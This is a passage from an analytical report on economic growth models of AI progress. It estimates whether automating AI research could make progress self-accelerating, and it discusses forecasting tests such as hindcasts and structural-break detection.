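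R = [γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here E is experimental compute, L is human and AI labour, and γ sets the weight of compute. When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. The next table keeps compute fixed, sets γ to one half and multiplies labour (own arithmetic).

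| σ | Effort with 10x labour | Effort with 100x labour | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.58 | 4.6x | 35x | None |
| 1 | 3.2x | 10x | None |
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| Near 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |

This changes the condition for fully automated research to accelerate with compute fixed. When σ is above 1, λ must exceed β. When σ equals 1, (1 − γ) × λ must exceed β, which is harder to meet when research depends more on compute. When σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, meaning that discoveries get easier as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, since even a constant number of human researchers would then produce an explosion.

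The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If companies responded by raising compute per employee more than proportionally, σ is above 1. A regression of compute per employee on relative prices puts σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so researchers and compute look like good substitutes.

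The other version counts experiments instead of operations. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as a frontier training run, each one gets more expensive as frontier models grow, even while chips get cheaper. Adding training compute to the regression to allow for this gives an estimated elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

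The contradiction probably reflects the data more than AI research. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments constant. The logarithm of compute per employee then equals the logarithm of training compute, minus the logarithm of headcount, minus a constant. Once the regression controls for training compute, the price coefficient can only capture variation in headcount, so an estimate near zero mostly shows that headcount didn't respond much to prices.

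The one-third figure also looks doubtful. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and experiments used the rest. The press report may have separated training from research differently. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in the ratio over the decade would.

The result that favours substitution is not robust either. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but adjusting the price of compute lowers their estimate from 2.58 to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is below 1, though not significantly. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job postings.

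More observations of the same kind would not settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a developer could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Human researchers still do much of the work, so a model of the present needs a condition that applies under partial automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would speed up even if human labour, compute and other outside inputs stayed fixed. This self-sustaining acceleration is a weaker condition than capability going to infinity.

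Their condition follows from tracing a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency around the loop:

1. Better algorithms raise capability by *c* per cent.
2. Each per cent of capability raises research effort by *e* per cent, so effort rises by *e × c* per cent.
3. The extra effort raises the yearly gain in A by λ × e × c per cent.
4. The higher level of A also changes the yearly gain directly, by 1 − β per cent.

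The growth rate of A rises only if the yearly gain rises by more than A itself did, that is, by more than one per cent. So λ × e × c + 1 − β must exceed 1. Moving β across and dividing by it, as long as β is positive, gives:

(λ ÷ β) × e × c > 1

In this model, an intelligence explosion requires the product of three factors to exceed one: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to algorithms. Machines able to design better machines might not cause an explosion, because the ability to do research doesn't guarantee that any of these factors is large. I. J. Good, the statistician who introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, thought such machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

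Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1. They set the response of capability to algorithms at 6.5, the value of *k* in the capability equation, so multiplying A by *e* (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the ECI. The condition then requires each ECI point to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would have been self-sustaining at Anthropic if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made research 15 per cent more productive.

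The choice of capability scale doesn't affect the result. If each point were half as large, the response to algorithms would be 13 and the threshold about 7.7 per cent per point, but every model would also gain twice as many points.

To estimate the actual response, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from Claude. They compare this with a rise of 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Spread evenly, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point (ln 4 ÷ 16). Multiplying the terms around the loop then gives 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56, a little over half the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points (own arithmetic).

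A loop at 0.56 still speeds up progress. If the elasticities stay constant, it multiplies the long-run growth that outside inputs would produce by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 (own arithmetic). But growth stops accelerating once the outside inputs stop accelerating.

### How firm is the 9 per cent?

The fourfold gain is the weakest number in the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4x to 2x, and an earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The survey also concerned Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

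People who answer such surveys are usually thinking of their own work, which is only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If staff have a one-third weight in research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies effort by only 1.6 (the cube root of 4). The table applies the same 16 points to several measures (own arithmetic).

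| Measure of AI's contribution | Gain | Per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer, 2024 to mid-2026 | 8x | 13% | 0.84 |
| Survey of Anthropic staff | 4x | 9% | 0.56 |
| METR's survey, upper figure | 2x | 4% | 0.28 |
| Anthropic survey, staff weighted at one third | 1.6x | 3% | 0.19 |
| METR's survey, lower figure | 1.4x | 2% | 0.14 |

Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and even by that measure the loop falls short of the threshold. But these figures are averages, and the condition depends on the latest points. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last nine of the 16 points, the response over those nine would have been 15 per cent a point and the loop would have reached 1. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been increasing.

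They also describe a way to estimate the response without asking anyone. It treats AI labour as the product of inference compute and a quality term, and older work by Epoch AI implies that one ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. The response of research effort is this percentage times the share of research spending that goes to inference. For the response to reach 15 per cent, inference would have to take about half of research spending at the higher value, and slightly more than all of it at the lower one (own arithmetic). No public figures exist for that share, but OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests it is rising quickly. The 15 to 30 per cent range comes from dividing the results of two separate studies of older models, so it is not a strong reason to rule out acceleration.

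The other two factors could also change the answer. With Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops to 8 per cent, and the fourfold survey result would already exceed it. With a return of 0.63, the threshold is 24 per cent. Lowering 6.5 to 5.1, which would bring the growth model closer to the measured ECI trend, raises the threshold from 15 to 20 per cent.

The 6.5 figure also comes from differences in training compute, not in algorithms. If many algorithmic improvements depend on scale, better algorithms would add less when compute is fixed, which is the case the condition describes. On balance, the evidence favours a loop below the threshold in mid-2026, but ruling out a value above 1 would require better data on all three factors.

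### Several loops at once

Algorithms are not the only thing AI can improve. It can raise revenue, which buys chips, and help to design better chips. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, gives a condition for any number of such loops, which Cunningham and colleagues use in their fuller models. It arranges the elasticities in a matrix, with one row and one column for each thing that accumulates. Here is a made-up example with two:

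| | 1% more algorithmic efficiency | 1% more compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly gain in efficiency rises by | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Yearly gain in compute rises by | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Growth accelerates when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the overall strength of the mutually reinforcing loops, exceeds 1. In the example, neither algorithms nor compute could accelerate alone, because 0.8 and 0.6 are both below 1, but together they can, because the eigenvalue is 1.02. When there are two variables and both values are below 1, growth accelerates if the product of the cross-effects (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is larger than the product of the shortfalls from 1 (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08).

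For a single AI company, the condition depends on the sum of three channels. The algorithm loop contributes 0.56, based on the survey figures. Revenue spent on training compute contributes the elasticity of revenue with respect to effective compute, which is about 0.41 if all revenue growth comes from better models. Revenue spent on research compute contributes about 0.27, which is 0.41 times a return of 1 times compute's two-thirds share in research. The sum is 1.24, above the threshold. If the fourfold gain applies only to staff, the sum is 0.87 (own arithmetic).

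Cunningham and colleagues don't calibrate this version, partly because loops through the economy are slower. The sum also assumes that investment rises in proportion to revenue and that the company can buy chips without raising their price. Still, it suggests that a loop too weak to accelerate on algorithms alone could accelerate if growing sales also fed it. A shortage of chips or investors would then stop the acceleration.

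Chan and colleagues report that Davidson and his co-authors also found, in the same work, that some research tasks can resist automation without preventing explosive growth if AI takes over the rest quickly enough in both software and hardware. Neither paper has data on which tasks resist automation.

### Narrow and broad capability

The condition treats capability as one quantity, but the algorithm loop needs only the abilities that are useful in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as opposed to the broad ones that raise economic output. Code optimisations are easy to check automatically, so AI could become very good at them without becoming much better at work where good results are hard to recognise. Algorithmic efficiency would then accelerate with little effect on economic output.

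For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep raising it fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues add a term to the condition for the percentage change in broad capability's response to better algorithms when A rises by one per cent. If a lack of data in medicine or law makes this response weaken as A rises, the term is negative and the condition is harder to meet. Their calibration can't test this because it uses the ECI for both kinds of capability.

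Acceleration can also run out within AI research. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total cost by a factor of 1.8. Making it a hundred times as efficient raises the factor to 1.98, and no further improvement to that process can raise it above 2 (own arithmetic). Progress would look explosive for a while and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. In METR's trial with a small language model, agents similarly found cheap improvements early, then gained almost nothing from spending more than a few thousand dollars per run.

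### Two revisions from August and October 2026

Many models express AI progress as a power of A. If the yearly gain in A is proportional to A raised to any power above 1, A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a convenient but extreme result. In the 17-month example, where each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last, that date is 19 months away (own arithmetic).

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth can accelerate without A becoming infinite at a finite date. For example, if the yearly gain in A is proportional to A × log A, A grows faster than any exponential but is always finite. It would be hard to tell from past data whether the gain follows this formula or is proportional to A raised to a power slightly above 1.

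Ord traces the difference to generation time, the time it takes for an improved AI system to produce the next one. Even if each generation improves on the last by a larger factor, A can reach infinity in finite time only if generation time shrinks towards zero. Chan and colleagues note that frontier training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model without retraining it from the start. Ord's result doesn't change the condition for acceleration, but it shows that acceleration alone doesn't imply that A reaches infinity in finite time. It also gives modellers a reason to measure generation time, which the equations with continuous feedback leave out.

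Ord also points out that models in which better algorithms only supply more copies of the same AI describe an explosion of labour, not of intelligence. Tadepalli similarly objects that, in the standard model, enough first-year students could do the work of one outstanding researcher.

Tadepalli's own model, from October, divides AI research into tasks and separates progress in capability, the share of tasks AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The returns to both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate with compute and human labour fixed. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute is spread over more and more tasks.

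In Tadepalli's model the lower return determines the outcome, whereas in the September condition the factors multiply, so a large one can offset a small one.

The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by that of research staff, both in logarithms, or 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07. The return for capability takes more steps to estimate because nobody has a list of all research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's 50% time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than the horizon. From the lengths of 96 timed METR tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the horizon growth that came from more compute, and accounting for how a shortage in one task can limit the others, he gets a return of 3.45.

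The result for capability holds under some large changes in assumptions. If success in one task could not compensate at all for failure in another, the return would still be 1.35 (own arithmetic). The assumption about the horizon is harder to defend, because a model fails half the time at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and METR's tasks may not be typical of AI research.

Tadepalli varied all six inputs at random within the published ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that the return to efficiency is the lower of the two in 80 per cent of draws. Knowing efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 per cent for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency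 growth accelerates, compared with 85 per cent in the fastest fifth.

That growth rate comes largely from the fall in the price of running open-weight models, so it has the same wide intervals as the price studies and is subject to the same doubts about distillation. Tadepalli also chose to count only staff as research effort, which is the denominator. His model leaves out experimental compute, so it can't represent the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu were looking for. If research effort tripled every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return for efficiency would fall from 1.07 to 0.84 (own arithmetic), and his central case would no longer accelerate.

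## Testing a model against the facts

A growth model with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any set of smooth trends. A good fit is therefore evidence for a model only if a wrong model would probably have fitted badly. Some tests are much harder for a wrong model to pass than others, and the four below start with the easiest.

### Counting predictions

The three-equation model of compute, capability and algorithms matches four measured trends, but the modeller put most of them in.

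| Trend | How the model matches it |
| --- | --- |
| Training compute grows 5x a year | The modeller assumes the growth of spending and of chip performance |
| The ECI rises in a straight line | The modeller chose a logarithmic equation that gives a straight line |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows about 3x a year | The modeller calibrates the return to research to give this |
| The ECI rises 14 points a year | The other assumptions imply a rate, which can be right or wrong |

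That leaves one prediction, and a modeller who adjusts the response of capability to compute until the last line comes out right has none.

Douglas and Verstyuk's model of papers, patents and benchmarks has a better ratio of facts to parameters, because it fits only the level of each output series. Douglas and Verstyuk report these fits:

| Output | Observations | R² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patents | 25 | 0.93 |
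| Papers | 26 | 0.88 |
| Computer chess ratings | 22 | 0.79 |
| Index of benchmark records | 14 | 0.73 |
| Language modelling | 9 | 0.71 |
| Image classification | 12 | 0.66 |

R² is the share of a series' variation that a model accounts for, so a perfect fit has an R² of 1. When a series rises steadily, most of its variation is the rise itself, so almost anything else that rose over the same years will account for it. For example, two unrelated series might each grow at a constant rate for ten years, with random scatter around each trend equal to half a year's growth. Regressing the logarithm of one on the logarithm of the other, which econometricians call a nonsense regression, gives an R² of about 0.94 (own arithmetic), slightly higher than the best fit in the table.

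Douglas and Verstyuk's test is somewhat harder than that, because they don't adjust the slope. A wrong growth rate therefore lowers a model's R², but surprisingly little. On a perfectly smooth series, a model that predicts only half the true growth rate has an R² of 0.75, and one that predicts two thirds of it has an R² of 0.89 (own calculation).

Comparing the growth rates directly is more informative. Only the level differs between the six outputs, so the model predicts the same growth for all of them over any given period. But papers and patents double every ten years, while the benchmark index and the chess ratings double every two and a half to three years, so one prediction can't be right for both groups. Douglas and Verstyuk attribute the mismatch to AI's rising share of all computing. If computing capital for AI had grown as fast as the compute of milestone training runs between 2010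 and 2022, the model would fit the benchmark index and most other outputs better. This explanation is plausible, but it adds an assumption after the fact and doesn't improve the fit for papers.

The errors also follow a pattern that R² does not show. Papers and patents mostly lie above the model's line in the early decades and below it in the last one, while the benchmark results do the reverse.

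The "AI winters" of the 1970s and late 1980s, when funding for the field collapsed, don't stand out as exceptions to the model, but this is only weak additional evidence for it. The data before 2000 have only one observation per decade, so they could easily miss a slump of a few years. The inputs also cover all American computing and computer scientists, so a funding crisis in AI would hardly show up in them.

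### Checking parameters against each other

The one prediction of the three-equation model combines numbers from separate studies. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, and each unit of natural logarithm adds 6.5 ECI points, capability should rise by

6.5 × (ln 5 + ln 3) = 17.6 points a year.

Epoch AI measures 14 points a year since September 2024, or 6 for models without step-by-step reasoning.

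This comparison depends on the unit of the 6.5. If it meant 6.5 points for every tenfold increase in compute, the prediction would be 7.6 points a year (own arithmetic), which is only about half the measured rate but a fair match for the non-reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues describe regressing the ECI on "log(compute)", which doesn't specify the base. But they use the 6.5 as an elasticity, with capability defined as the exponential of the ECI, and that is correct only if the logarithm is natural.

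The capability scores of Ho and colleagues support this reading once they are converted to the public ECI scale. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on that scale and GPT-5 scores 150. In the paper, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on the Claude version. The paper's slope across all models, 0.22 units per natural logarithm of compute, converts to 5.2 to 6.5 ECI points. Its slope within families of models that share a recipe, 0.168, converts to 4.0 to 4.9 (own arithmetic).

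| ECI points per natural logarithm of compute | Predicted rise per year |
| --- | --- |
| 6.5, regression across models | 17.6 |
| 4.0 to 4.9, within model families | 10.8 to 13.4 |
| 3.9, if 6.5 absorbs all algorithmic progress | 10.5 |
| 2.8, if 6.5 is misread as points per factor of ten | 7.6 |

The regression slope may include gains from better algorithms as well as from compute, and the third row adjusts for this. In the extreme case, algorithms improve 3x every time compute grows 5x, and the slope measures their combined effect. The response to compute alone is then 6.5 × ln 5 ÷ ln 15, or 3.9.

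The earlier data suggest that the slope absorbs a good deal of algorithmic progress. If it didn't, capability should also have risen 17.6 ECI points a year before 2024. Ho and colleagues find that it rose 0.352 units a year until April 2024. That is 8 to 10 ECI points a year, much closer to the 10.5 in the third row.

The measured 14 points lie between the two extremes, so the model passes, but it would also have passed with quite different parameters. If compute grows 5x a year, a rise of 14 points a year implies that algorithms improve 1.7x a year with a slope of 6.5, or 7.5x a year with a slope of 3.9 (own arithmetic). The check rules out a model with 20x algorithmic progress and a slope of 6.5, which would predict 30 points a year, but it can't distinguish between most of the published estimates.

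The choice of dates can also produce a match. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024 and o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, a rise of 17.6 points a year, exactly as predicted. Starting instead with o1, released three months after o1-mini, gives 13.4 points a year (own arithmetic). The 90 per cent interval for o1-mini's score alone is 5 points wide.

The rise of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models is not a reliable test, even though 5x yearly growth in compute with a slope of 3.9 gives a similar 6.2. The two figures are comparable only if the compute behind those models kept growing 5x a year while their algorithms did not improve. Developers may instead have moved their largest runs and best researchers to reasoning models, and they publish too little about compute for anyone to check.

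A close match can be weaker evidence than a rough one when the prediction relies on the data used to test it. Ho and colleagues' within-family slope and their estimate of 6x algorithmic progress imply that capability rises 0.57 units a year, and they measure a rise of 0.55. But they derived the 6x from the same capability scores, so the two figures could hardly have differed much. The ECI doesn't have this problem, because Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark results alone.

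### Predicting hidden data

A hindcast avoids most of these difficulties by fitting a model to early data and scoring it on later data. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, ran hindcasts for 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, each with 10 to 39 years of prices and production. The procedure is simple:

1. Pick a past year and hide all later data.
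2. Fit each proposed law to the data that remain.
3. Forecast the unit cost in each hidden year, and record the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the actual cost.
4. Repeat for every possible starting year, law and technology.

The best-known laws differ in how they explain progress. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of what anyone does. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, often because producers learn from experience. Goddard's law relates cost to annual production instead, so progress comes from economies of scale. Other candidate laws combine two of these.

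Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. William Nordhaus's law, which combines the two, fitted the early data well but made large, erratic errors on the later data. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting and dropped the law from the comparison. AI models that have one term for time and another for compute, like the scaling-law equation behind the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress, may overfit in the same way.

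Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. They also grew quickly as forecasts extended further into the future. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that solar electricity for homes would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. The expected error was a factor of two for 2020 and a factor of more than five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain why errors grow like this. They treat the logarithm of cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

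y this year = y last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the average yearly change. If a technology scattered around a fixed line, an unusually good year would not help predict the next one. In a random walk, every shock shifts the level permanently, so shocks accumulate. Their tests on 53 technologies favoured the random walk, especially for short forecasts.

A forecast τ years ahead misses for two reasons. It can't anticipate the shocks of those years, and it multiplies any error in the estimated drift by τ. If *K* is the typical size of a yearly shock and the modeller has *m* past yearly changes, the typical error is

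K × √(τ + τ² ÷ m)

| Years ahead | Typical error with 5 past changes | Typical error with 20 past changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 K | 1.0 K |
| 2 | 1.7 K | 1.5 K |
| 5 | 3.2 K | 2.5 K |
| 10 | 5.5 K | 3.9 K |

The figures are this report's own calculations and assume independent shocks. Farmer and Lafond found that a good year tends to follow another good year, which makes long-range errors larger. The trend in frontier training compute since 2020 belongs in the first of the two error columns. The ECI trend since September 2024 is based on only about two yearly changes, so its error five years ahead would be 4.2 K. Intervals based on the scatter around a fitted line tend to be too narrow, according to several studies that Farmer and Lafond cite.

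One remedy for short series is to pool many technologies and assume that they all follow the same kind of process. This method gave a chance of about 5 per cent that solar modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. AI has too few independent series for a comparable pool. A modeller who uses error rates from solar panels and aluminium has to assume that AI progress is no more erratic than progress in those technologies.

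Plain extrapolation is the natural benchmark for a growth model, since a model with three equations should forecast better than a straight line. Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through frontier AI capability up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They chose this date because it was close to the worst possible for extrapolation, since reasoning models appeared immediately afterwards.

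A growth model would not have done much better than a line that continued the earlier rate. The within-family slope of 0.168, with compute growing 5x a year and algorithms improving 3x, gives a rise of 0.46 units a year. Frontier capability rose 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards, so the model is too fast for the first period and too slow for the second. Its error for the second period is 0.23 units a year, compared with 0.34 for the line (own arithmetic). A true hindcast would use only scores and estimates that existed in April 2024, but this slope comes from capability scores that Ho and colleagues calculated in 2025.

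The tester must also decide whether to test the model with the actual values of its inputs or with forecasts of them. Wright's law forecasts the cost at a given level of production, so anyone who wants the cost in a given year has to forecast production first. Likewise, a model of AI progress might predict capability well from the compute that developers actually used, but badly from the compute that people expected them to use. The first result would support the model's capability equation, but only the second would show how useful the model is for planning.

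Forecasts published in advance are harder to adjust to fit the facts. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues extrapolated frontier capability to 4.4 units by October 2028, rising 0.55 units a year. The public ECI has risen 14 points a year, or 0.48 to 0.59 of their units, which is in line with the forecast. About half of the period measured came before the forecast, so this agreement is a weak test so far. They also translated the forecast into a time horizon of 17 weeks, far beyond the 16-hour limit of METR's current tasks.

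### Finding a rival that fits

A model can pass all three tests and still be wrong about the future if another model would also pass them. An example is the pair of capability formulas from Cunningham and colleagues, the usual A × T and the scale-dependent min(A, T) × T. In the second formula, better algorithms help only until A reaches T.

In this made-up example, algorithms improve 3x every year, and compute grows 5x a year until year 2 and then stops.

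| Year | A | T | A × T | min(A, T) × T |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 | 150 | 500 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| 2 | 450 | 2,500 | 1,125,000 | 1,125,000 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 2,500 | 3,375,000 | 3,375,000 |
| 4 | 4,050 | 2,500 | 10,125,000 | 6,250,000 |
| 5 | 12,150 | 2,500 | 30,375,000 | 6,250,000 |

Even perfect data from the first two years could not distinguish the models, because T stays above A. The models still agree a year after compute stops growing, so a modeller who saw no slowdown in that year might wrongly reject the second model. By year 5, one model's prediction is almost five times the other's, a gap of 10 ECI points at 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm, and the gap widens every year.

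The date when the models diverge is also arbitrary, because algorithmic efficiency has no natural unit. Starting it at 5 instead of 50 would delay the divergence by about two years. If algorithms improved faster than compute grew, A would eventually overtake T even if compute kept growing.

Cunningham and colleagues add a third possibility. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they were working towards large runs. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount of compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for and find such methods, and progress could continue even though all the algorithms discovered so far depend on scale.

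### Date or compute on the horizontal axis

Forecasters face the same problem when they decide whether to plot METR's time horizon against the date or against effective compute. If compute has grown steadily, both charts show a straight line on a logarithmic scale. But extending those lines would give different forecasts if compute growth slowed.

Suppose capability rises *k* points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, plus *c* points a year for other reasons. With compute growing 5x a year, every row of this table gives the measured gain of 14 points a year (own arithmetic).

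| k | From compute, per year | From everything else, c | Implied algorithmic progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.0 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 21x a year |
| 5.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3.3x a year |
| 6.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7x a year |
| 8.7 | 14.0 | 0 | None |

If compute stopped growing, capability would keep rising 9.2 points a year under the first row and would stop rising under the last. A regression on frontier models can't distinguish between the rows, because that requires comparing models released at the same date with different compute, or at different dates with the same compute. Including only record-breaking models removes most of those pairs.

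Real data don't lie exactly on a line, so the regression can estimate *k*, but only from the small departures from the trend. If the correlation between date and the logarithm of compute is 0.95, the standard error of *k* is 3.2 times what it would be if the two were unrelated. Adding observations along the same trend reduces the standard error only slowly.

Older technologies have the same ambiguity. Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979 that if cost falls exponentially and cumulative production grows exponentially, Moore's law and Wright's law describe the same data. For example, if cost halves every six years and production doubles every three, cost also falls 29 per cent with each doubling of production. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every one of their 62 cases, which explains why the two laws forecast almost equally well. *How well do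 experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' forecast errors and found that they had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases, so averaging the two forecasts would remove little of the error.

The argument for using the date is mainly practical. Many forces speed up or slow down a technology's progress, and their effects may roughly cancel. For example, better chips helped engineers design the next generation, but each generation was harder to make. A forecaster who models only one force may do worse than one who extends the trend. Using the date also avoids the need to estimate algorithmic efficiency, which is far more uncertain than the date.

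Most people who favour the date over effective compute would admit that a complete halt in investment would break the trend. It is then hard to see why a moderate slowdown wouldn't bend it at all, which is an argument for effective compute. Chips may also be a poor comparison. Wright's law describes how producers get better at making something as they make more of it, whereas an AI model's time horizon depends on how much went into training it, so the size of the input is a more natural variable.

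Putting the date on the axis is sensible for a short forecast with no expected change in investment, because it requires fewer estimates. But the resulting trend has no term for compute, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a change in compute. Using effective compute instead makes that prediction possible, but the table shows that the result depends on the split between compute and algorithms, which can't be estimated from the trend.

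### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct way to separate the effects of compute and algorithms is to train an old recipe and a new one at several sizes each, as Gundlach and colleagues did with LSTMs and Transformers. In the made-up example, if capability depends on A × T, switching from the year 2 algorithms to the year 4 ones is equivalent to multiplying compute by nine in every run. If it depends on min(A, T) × T, the switch is equivalent to multiplying compute by only 1.1 at T = 500, but by 5.6 at T = 2,500. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for estimates of algorithmic efficiency at several scales, which would show how much algorithmic improvements help when compute is fixed.

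The sizes must differ enough to tell the two predictions apart. More families of models that share a recipe would also help, since Ho and colleagues had only three.

Outside events can partly substitute for an experiment when they change an input for reasons unrelated to technical progress. Lafond's *Forecasting Technological Progress* lists a study that uses the Second World War to test whether stimulating demand lowers costs. In peacetime, cheaper goods also sell more, so it is hard to tell whether higher production lowers costs or the reverse, but wartime orders depended much less on price. A comparable event in AI would be a developer losing access to new chips for reasons unrelated to its research. If its models kept improving at the old rate without the developer copying better-supplied rivals, this would suggest that progress depends less on compute than the effective-compute models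 assume.

Cases where the input falls would be the most useful for testing a model. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely dropped much in their data, which made it hard to test Goddard's law properly. Frontier training compute has the same limitation, because it has not had a sustained fall since 2020. A smaller run by one developer is not enough, because that developer can still use what it has learned from its rivals and from its own earlier large runs.

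## Finding breaks in past trends

A growth model that fits a steady trend can be badly wrong when the trend changes. Economists call it a structural break when the level or slope of a trend changes by more than its ordinary scatter. Training compute began to grow faster around 2010, and a group of unusually large models appeared around 2015. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and measured capability has risen faster since. Some apparent breaks, however, result only from a change in the test.

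### Jumps, bends and changes of measure

On a logarithmic chart, growth at a constant rate is a straight line. If the level jumps, the line shifts up or down but keeps the same slope. If the growth rate changes, the line bends without a gap.

If a quantity grows 3x a year, a one-off tripling puts it permanently one year ahead of its old trend. If its growth rises to 9x a year instead, it gains another year on the old trend every year. After one year, the quantity has grown ninefold in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart. After three years, it has grown 81-fold with the one-off tripling and 729-fold with the faster growth.

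A temporary change in slope has the same lasting effect as a jump in the trend. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons doubled about every 3.5 months in 2024 and 2025, compared with every seven months before. If the old pace returned after two years, horizons would remain about ten times as long as on the old trend, or two years ahead of it. One commenter on the essay sees this pattern in the 80% horizons, which barely rose after GPT-4, then rose quickly, and then went back to the earlier slope. Another replies that the 50% horizons show no such clear slowdown.

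A new way of measuring can look like either kind of break. Scores jump if every tester switches to an easier procedure on the same day, and the trend steepens if they switch one by one over a year. The chart looks the same as it would after a real break, so the best check is to measure some models with both the old and new procedures.

### Testing for a break

The simplest test compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a break date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test has to penalise the extra parameters. The two usual scores, for which lower is better, are:

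AIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + 2k

BIC = n × ln(RSS ÷ n) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. (Constants that are the same for every model don't matter.)

Epoch AI ran this test on the 17 models that set a record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025.

| Model | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
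| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two joined lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The best break date was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. Adding the second line reduces the squared error by about 42 per cent (own arithmetic), more than enough to outweigh both penalties. But the 90 per cent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3.1x.

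The BIC penalty for choosing a break date may also be too small. Epoch AI tried 5,000 possible dates and counted the choice of date as one parameter, although searching through dates gives the two lines many chances to fit noise. If the search counted as three parameters, the BIC would favour the single line (own arithmetic).

The test also didn't include a smooth curve. The next table compares two joined lines, with slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, to the quadratic curve that stays closest to them over the two years on each side of the bend (own arithmetic).

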